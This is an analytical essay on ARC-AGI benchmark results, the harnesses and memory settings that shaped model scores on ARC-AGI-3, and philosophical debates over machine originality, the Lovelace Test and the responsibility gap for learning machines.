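Much of CompressARC's performance comes from its design, which *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* calls "heavily engineered". Liao and Gu built symmetries into the network, so it still treats a puzzle as the same one if the examples are reordered, the colours are swapped, or the grids are rotated or reflected. It does not have to learn separately that a rule for red squares could also hold for blue ones. They also added operations suited to grids, such as passing information along a row. CompressARC therefore needs almost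 no experience, but it starts with considerable knowledge of what ARC puzzles are like, which Chollet's measure would count as priors.

### How the grid puzzles lost their difficulty

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has run competitions on his tests since 2024. The best entry that year scored 53.5 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It used *test-time training*, which adjusts a network's weights on a puzzle's own examples before the network answers. That December, OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length before replying, did so well that ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) told readers to revise all their intuitions about AI.

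ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine more steps. The foundation tested them on more than 400 people without training, who took about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the older puzzles. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

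The foundation suspects that practice explains part of the rise. Its paper on the next test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how developers can have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. This loop can produce millions of puzzles. Chollet had wanted a test that nobody could practise for, and had chosen puzzles he thought would be hard to generate automatically.

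The paper's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. ARC files store colours as numbers. The foundation's instructions to the model did not mention ARC or explain the numbers, but in its reasoning Gemini correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This suggests that ARC data was well represented in its training, though it does not show that Google trained it on ARC deliberately or how much the exposure raised its score.

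### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to press something, see what changes, guess the aim, and plan. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. The other 110 games, which the foundation keeps private, are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

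To measure human performance, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They got $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Each person had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at a game, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered including a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

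The statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. Most of the ten may have failed at a particular game, and the foundation dropped or reworked games that too few could finish. The efficiency baseline for each level also includes only the people who completed it. The foundation ranks them by how many actions they used and takes the upper median, which is the third best if four or five finished.

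If the baseline for a level is h actions and the system uses a, the level scores

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 100 per cent. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, suppose a system matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and four times as many on level 3, and then gets stuck. Its score is

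(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 = 11 per cent

although it completed three levels of the five. A low score can thus mean that a system failed, or that it succeeded wastefully. Only actions in the game count. The system can reason for as long as it likes between them.

### From under 1 per cent to nearly 100

These are results on the semi-private games, the 55 that the foundation uses to test commercial models:

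| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March figure reflects a revision made in April. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scores as first published, when the baseline was the second-best of ten players. Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 per cent on that baseline, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 per cent. The revision made little difference to how the models compared with people.

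In July, Alberto projected the trend forward in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and thought models might reach the top of the scale by the end of the year. OpenAI's Astra reached it less than two months later, in one of its two setups. On 28 October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the same two figures and noted that OpenAI's announcement had highlighted the higher one.

### What a harness supplies

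A language model only turns one text into another. To play a game, it needs software, called a *harness*, that shows it each frame, passes its moves to the game, and controls how much of the earlier turns it can see. A harness may also contain tools, plans or hints, so a score can reflect the work of whoever wrote the harness.

In an experiment the foundation ran before the launch, researchers built harnesses with access to only three public games, and the foundation then tested them on others. Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent with a harness from Duke University. On another game it scored 0 with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with harnesses made for the test measure the designers' intelligence, and it kept those scores off its official leaderboard.

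It also concluded that the models' main problem was not seeing the grid, because the same model could win through the same interface with the right strategy. But solving one game shows only that the model's perception was good enough for that game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception limits performance more than planning does.

Memory mattered a great deal. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its own short replies. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had older material summarized instead of cut off, the score rose to 38.3 per cent. This was probably on the easier public games, where Sol had previously scored 13.3 per cent, because that would fit the "tripled"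 in the title. The result is therefore hard to compare with the 30.2 per cent for Opus 5.

Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark were still not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair, even if they differed between companies. The Decoder, in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, took this as an admission that the official test had put Sol at a disadvantage.

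When Astra appeared, the foundation tested it both ways. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
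| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Astra did about equally well at every level of effort shown when its memory was intact, but more reasoning helped a lot when it had only notes, perhaps because it had to reconstruct what it had lost. The adapter people supplied lets the model retain what it has found out. It contains no information about any game, so the extra 36 points at maximum effort did not come from someone supplying rules or strategies. No human tester had to play without the ability to retain what they had learned, so the adapter score seems more relevant for a comparison with people. The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, because they are tested under the same conditions.

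Other harnesses give the model a method for investigating games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 95.4 per cent without any change to its weights. The team reported this result itself, and it reran low-scoring games on a stronger setting and kept the better score. Still, the harness supplies only the method, and the model has to find the rules of each game.

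Astra did something similar without being told to. ARC Prize observed it turning games into compact logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track them. The foundation had predicted in March that the best ideas from harnesses would become part of the models, as had already happened with step-by-step reasoning. By September, a model could use on its own a method that people had been writing into harnesses that summer.

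### Do these models learn from as little as people do?

Within a single game, Astra learns as people do. It used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. No earlier system came close to this efficiency. AlphaZero, for example, needed hundreds of times as many games as a professional plays. ARC Prize says that Astra surpasses the human baseline in efficiency, but does not claim that it has general intelligence.

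The count of actions excludes anything learned before the first move. People come to the test centre with years of experience, often including video games. The models were trained on far more text than a person could read, and had an unknown amount of practice on puzzles. Chollet's formula would not penalize them for most of the text, since it includes only information relevant to the task. It would penalize practice on similar games heavily, but companies rarely disclose how much of it their models were given.

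There is some evidence that Opus 5 had such practice. ARC Prize credited its jump in July to stronger logical reasoning. Anthropic has not explained the gain, and The Decoder points out that the company developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 on those games. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it had not learned them by playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on games of this type. Two games are too few to settle the matter, and they are not evidence about Astra.

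The private games guard against memorizing particular solutions, but less well against general practice at small grid games, because all 135 share the same format, few keys and list of core knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) extends this worry to the whole series, which may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet conceded in 2019 that nobody had shown that a good ARC score predicts success at anything else. Psychologists can check a test for people against performance at school or work. A similar check for models would compare their ARC scores with how fast they learn unfamiliar tasks that look nothing like grid games.

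Counting actions also leaves out how much computation a system uses. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that ARC systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. At the rates the foundation paid, a human tester cost less than $21 a game. Chollet treated computational efficiency as separate from efficiency in learning from experience, so a model can learn from little experience while using a lot of computation.

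Astra carries what it learns on one level to the next, and the later levels are hard to complete otherwise. It keeps this knowledge in its notes and its running record of the game, and its weights do not change. When the session ends, the knowledge is lost unless someone saves the record and supplies it again. The human testers could not repeat a game, but they played about nine in a session and could remember earlier games without being given notes.

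## Does a learning machine do only what it is given?

In ARC-AGI-3, nobody tells a model the rules of a game or how to win, but people designed its training and chose the text it learned from. Whether it does only what people gave it depends on what "gave" means. The old objection runs together four claims, which would take different evidence to refute:

| Claim | What would refute it | A case |
|---|---|---|
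| Everything the machine does follows from its program, its data and chance | Behaviour that differs when all three are the same | Thompson's circuit made errors when its chip overheated, so the claim holds only if "data" includes physical conditions |
| Its makers could foresee what it does | Behaviour they could not predict or had ruled out | The claim fails for the robot that walked on its elbows, because its designers had assumed that no such gait existed |
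| Its makers supplied the knowledge it uses | Useful knowledge that was in neither the makers' heads nor the data | The claim fails for AlphaZero, which learned chess ideas that grandmasters then had to study |
| Its makers supplied its aims | An aim that does not derive from any goal people set | The claim holds for Samuel's program, which could not change the sign of piece advantage |

People often defend the objection by arguing for the easiest claim to defend, the one about program, data and chance. Marks writes in *Machines with Minds?* that programs' answers sometimes surprise him too, but always result from their programming. If "programming" covers the data, the random numbers and the hardware, he is right about every system in these cases. But, as with Samuel's reply to Wiener, it doesn't follow that anyone foresaw the answers or already had the knowledge behind them.

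The claim about knowledge has to be checked case by case. It holds for the number game, for instance, because Tenenbaum listed the concepts.

The claim that people supply a learning machine's aims has held up best, though they do not always supply the aim they intended, as Robert Feldt found with his aircraft brakes. Systems can also form smaller aims. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 has to work out what each game requires, but it does so because people gave it the task of completing the games.

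### Turing's answer about surprise

Turing considered a version of the objection in which a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he had calculated too little or too hastily. He might assume that two voltages were equal, forget he had assumed it, and be surprised by the result.

Turing expected a critic to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He thought this changed the subject from surprise to consciousness. He added that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. This is a fair answer, but it only stops surprise from counting against the machine and gives no reason to think the machine originated anything.

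Turing's next point was better: a mind presented with a fact does not see all its consequences at once. Millions of people know the rules of chess, for example, and those rules settle whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows the answer. Turing thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume otherwise, and people who assume this will see no merit in merely working consequences out.

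In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci objected that Turing had replaced the question of whether a machine can originate anything with whether it can surprise people. A machine can surprise people without originating anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that they called Turing's response "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst.

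The blog post *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015) quotes at length Bringsjord and colleagues' example of a robot on a car assembly line. A bug or a rare hardware error makes the robot attach the spare tyre to the bumper, and some designers happen to see this as the first step towards a new kind of car. Bringsjord and colleagues say that nobody would credit the robot with originating it.

They are right about the robot, but the example is less convincing against learning systems. The robot would have attached the tyre in the same place even if the result had been useless, and the designers did all the selecting. In Thompson's experiment, chance also produced the variations, but the system tested each one and built on those that worked. People wrote the test, but they did not pick out the promising circuits themselves.

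The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Bringsjord and colleagues that people originate something nearly every time they talk, since they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. Language models now do this routinely, so anyone who still denies that machines originate anything must be using a stricter standard.

A program can be unpredictable without being original, as one of Turing's programs shows. It used only 1,000 units of storage on the Manchester computer and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. He was making a different point, that people may fail to find the laws behind some behaviour even when those laws exist. But nobody would call the program original, since its author could have worked out every reply.

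Besides surprise, Turing's answer to Lovelace drew on learning machines, which Abramson (2008) argues in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* are central to understanding it. Discussing these machines, Turing wrote that most programs people could put into a machine would make it do something senseless or apparently random. He thought intelligent behaviour probably departs only slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of ordinary computation, without becoming random or getting stuck in pointless loops. The car robot's error was a random departure. A learning system also tries departures, but it keeps those that improve its results.

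### The Lovelace Test

Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) reports Bringsjord's complaint about the imitation game, that a machine which sounds human may show only how cunning its creators were. He and his colleagues wanted a test that trickery could not pass. In their Lovelace Test, a machine built by a designer passes only if it meets three conditions:

- It produces some output, such as a story or a design.
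- It can repeat the process that produced the output, so the result is not a fluke of the hardware.
- The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no machine can meet the last condition, because anyone with the resources to build the machine could, given enough time, also explain its output. According to this criticism, learning does not help, because the designer could work out which data would have led to that output. Bringsjord and colleagues similarly hold that failing to predict a system's output does not show that the system originated it.

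Whether a learning system fails the test depends on what counts as an explanation. DeepMind's engineers can explain how AlphaZero came to play a surprising move. Self-play adjusted its weights, and a search using those weights selected the move. If that is enough, every trained system fails, because the same kind of explanation is available for all of them. But it does not explain why the move is good, and if the designer has to explain that too, some systems may already have passed. Engineers who probed Thompson's circuit could not fully account for how it worked, although it repeated its behaviour reliably. If a better measuring instrument let them explain it, the circuit would then fail without having changed, so on this reading the test partly measures how much engineers have found out.

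It is also unclear whether a person could pass. Parents do not design their children, so nobody fits the role of designer. Suppose a future neuroscientist could trace a composer's new melody to her genes, training and brain state. If that explanation counted, the composer would fail, even though the melody people had admired was unchanged.

Abramson prefers to call a machine "created" rather than "designed", because a designer usually has the behaviour in mind beforehand. His example of creation without such a plan is God's creation of free human beings in Genesis. But a creator who knew everything could presumably explain whatever they did, so they would fail the Lovelace Test.

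Bringsjord would probably expect people to pass. Mind Matters lists consciousness, cognition and genuine creativity as the human features he thinks machines will not duplicate. If he is right, no mechanical explanation of the composer's brain would be complete. The test cannot settle whether he is right, because anyone applying it to a person must first decide whether a complete mechanical explanation is possible.

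### Riedl's version

Riedl dropped the condition about the designer. In his Lovelace 2.0 Test, a human evaluator chooses a type of work and a set of requirements, and the machine has to produce a work that meets them. His example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee can veto requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The work does not have to be beautiful, or better than an unskilled person could make.

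Riedl set no pass mark. To compare machines, each evaluator starts with one requirement and adds another each time the machine succeeds. Suppose three evaluators see the machine first fail at four, six and eight requirements. It has passed three, five and seven challenges, an average of five. Riedl describes the score as the average number of challenges passed, but his formula averages the positions of the first failures, which gives six here. The difference does not affect comparisons between machines.

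In 2014, Riedl wrote that no story generator could pass his test, mainly because most needed people to describe the story's world in advance. Today's language models can easily write the story about the talking cat. This is a gain in skill and breadth, but Riedl's test does not address Lovelace's question, because a machine gets the same score whether it invents a story or adapts one from its training text.

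In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) asked 46 Polish students of cognitive or computer science to tell images made by the program DALL-E 2 from pictures by human artists. In some conditions they did no better than chance. Gajewska used images that OpenAI had already chosen to publish, and the judges set no requirements, so this was not Riedl's test. One pair included Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss*, which a judge could have recognized. Even a fair test of this kind would show only that the pictures looked human-made, not that they were original, since a perfect forgery of a Klimt would also pass.

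### Are makers responsible for what they could not predict?

Whether makers can foresee what a learning machine does also matters when the machine causes harm. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions, even unwritten ones, transfer control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

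Learning machines make it harder to hold manufacturers responsible for what their products do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Even if engineers can prove that its average waiting time will eventually reach a minimum, they cannot rule out an individual wait as long as this one. The lift learns by trial and error, so it will make some errors even when it works as designed.

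According to Matthias, programmers lose more control with each new technique. They can inspect and correct written rules, but they cannot read a neural network's weights in the same way. A system that goes on learning after delivery keeps changing, and genetic programming puts machine-written code between programmers and their product. Matthias says genetic programming removes even the "minimal amount of control" they had left. That claim is too strong, because the AutoML-Zero team chose the operations, the three-part form and the scoring, even though it did not write the winning programs.

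He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can justly be held responsible.

One reply is that people can be responsible for a risk even if they can't predict the particular harm. A dog's owner who leaves the gate open may not know whom the dog will bite, but that hardly excuses the owner. One of Matthias's own examples supports this reply. The designers of a program for diagnosing lung cancer made it rarely miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. They had decided that some healthy patients would get false alarms, though they could not know which ones.

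Matthias accepts part of this in his footnotes, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, and that a society may accept a risky technology for its benefits. But he dismisses statistics on how often lifts perform well, because they do not guarantee that a lift will never make a mistake. Even without such a guarantee, somebody who installs a lift with a known error rate has accepted that rate. The law can also require people to pay when they are not personally at fault, as when an employer has to compensate the victim of an employee's carelessness.

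These replies narrow the responsibility gap but don't close it. Sometimes nobody could reasonably have anticipated even the kind of harm that occurred, and the elbow-walking robot shows that careful designers can misjudge what a search will find. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of ordinary accidents that are no one's fault through taxes and insurance. Makers can also be responsible for the aims they set, even when they don't foresee how the machine will achieve them.

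### What people are given

People do not begin with nothing either. Within about an hour of birth, babies turn further to follow a simple drawing of a face than to follow one with the same features scrambled. Older babies seem to expect objects to keep existing when out of sight. In an experiment that Karen Wynn published in 1992, five-month-olds saw a doll, then a screen that hid it, then a hand that placed a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two, as if the single doll surprised them.

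Psychologists disagree over what such experiments show. Babies may look longer at a scene because it is more familiar, or for other reasons unrelated to number. Five-month-olds have also had time to learn about objects. Experiments on newborns avoid most of the problem of prior learning but test fewer abilities. Researchers can control an animal's experience more strictly than a baby's. For example, chicks hatched in darkness prefer dots that move like a walking animal to dots that move in other ways. This shows that a brain can have such a preference before it has seen anything, but it doesn't show how much a human baby knows.

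The neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in 2019 that human genes could not list the brain's connections one by one. The arithmetic goes roughly like this:

- The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits.
- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. If each has 1,000 connections, there are 10¹⁴ in all.
- To specify where one connection goes, the genome would have to pick out one neuron in 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits.
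- The full list would therefore take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times as many as the genome can hold.

The microscopic worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing all the connections would take about 58,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million.

Zador argued that the human genome contains rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of connections, and that much of what animals can do is innate. A foal, for example, walks within hours of birth. Compact rules can produce a very large structure, as they do in a convolutional network. The genome is too small to list every connection, but that does not mean people must learn nearly everything, because its size does not show how much useful knowledge the wiring rules provide.

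People also get a great deal from each other. Turing used the example of Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, to argue that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. A child can learn in a few years to calculate with zero and place values, a system that took many generations to develop and that very few people would invent on their own.

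Deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language that no one had taught them. Before the late 1970s, many of these children knew only the gestures they used at home. When new schools in Managua brought them together, the teachers concentrated on Spanish, but the children developed the language among themselves. Younger children who joined later made it more regular than the signing they saw around them. This resembles self-play in that the children produced the examples they learned from. They still began with home gestures, a need to communicate and whatever inductive bias human children share.

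### Does a supplied starting point rule out originality?

If a machine cannot originate anything because its starting point came from outside, then neither can people, whose genes, first language and education also came from outside. Turing made a similar point when he asked whether anyone could be sure that his original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the comparison with genes, which arguably limit what a person can do in the same way that a program limits what a machine can do.

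A defender of the objection could accept the conclusion and say that nobody originates anything. That would be consistent, but the objection would then apply to people as much as to machines.

Another answer is that machines are given more than people are, or are given things that fit the task more closely. This is sometimes true. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go but, unlike a human professional, had no one to teach it strategy. A large language model is more like the professional, because it learns from what people have written. If originality depends on how much a learner is given, it is a matter of degree, and some machines may show more of it in a particular task than some people do.

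A third answer is that it matters where the starting point came from. People's innate abilities came from natural selection, a process without knowledge or intentions, so when a person uses one, nobody else had the idea first. A machine's starting point comes from people who may have had the idea already. This difference is real, and it explains why it matters that Thompson did not know how to build his circuit. But teachers also have ideas before their pupils do, and people still credit pupils with what they add.

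The comparison shows only that a learner can be original even if its starting point was supplied. It does not show that any machine is original, since that depends on what the machine added to its starting point. Turing set a modest standard for human originality. He compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in one above a critical size it keeps growing. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", producing on average less than one new idea for each idea they received, and only a few went on to produce whole theories. He wondered whether a machine could be made supercritical, but admitted that the analogy was not a convincing argument.

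### Aims, understanding and having a stake

The remaining replies point to something people have that these machines may lack. The cases give the most support to the reply about aims. Samuel's program could not choose to lose or to give up checkers. People's basic drives also came from outside, through evolution, and their upbringing shaped many of their other aims. But someone on a hunger strike can act against one of the strongest of those drives for the sake of a principle, and may later reject the principle too. Even if people only ever weigh one supplied aim against another, they have many conflicting aims and no fixed score that ranks them, whereas Samuel's and Thompson's systems each had a single score they had no means of rejecting. This difference concerns who chose the task, and does not show that the skill used to do it came from the makers.

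Others hold that people understand what they learn and machines do not. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. In reply, Turing proposed questioning the machine about its sonnet, as an examiner questions a student, and judging the machine by the same kind of evidence that people use to judge one another.

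By that standard the cases differ widely. AlphaZero could not explain its chess ideas, so researchers had to extract them from its network. Astra wrote down compact rules for the games it was playing, which is at least some of the evidence Turing had in mind. People would not always meet the standard either. Samuel's checkers experts could not put much of their knowledge into words, and most adults cannot state the rules of their own grammar. Researchers can test understanding if it means being able to explain and use what one knows, but none of these experiments can detect it if it means a conscious grasp that might be missing even when every answer is right.

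A person also has a stake in learning. A child who cannot make herself understood may go without a drink, and a professional who plays badly may lose her income. Nothing in the design of Samuel's program suggests that it minded losing. This difference may be a good reason not to blame or punish a machine, and may help explain why people persist with things that nobody scores. It has less to do with originality, since a mathematician who proves a theorem out of boredom, and does not care whether anyone reads it, has still proved something new.
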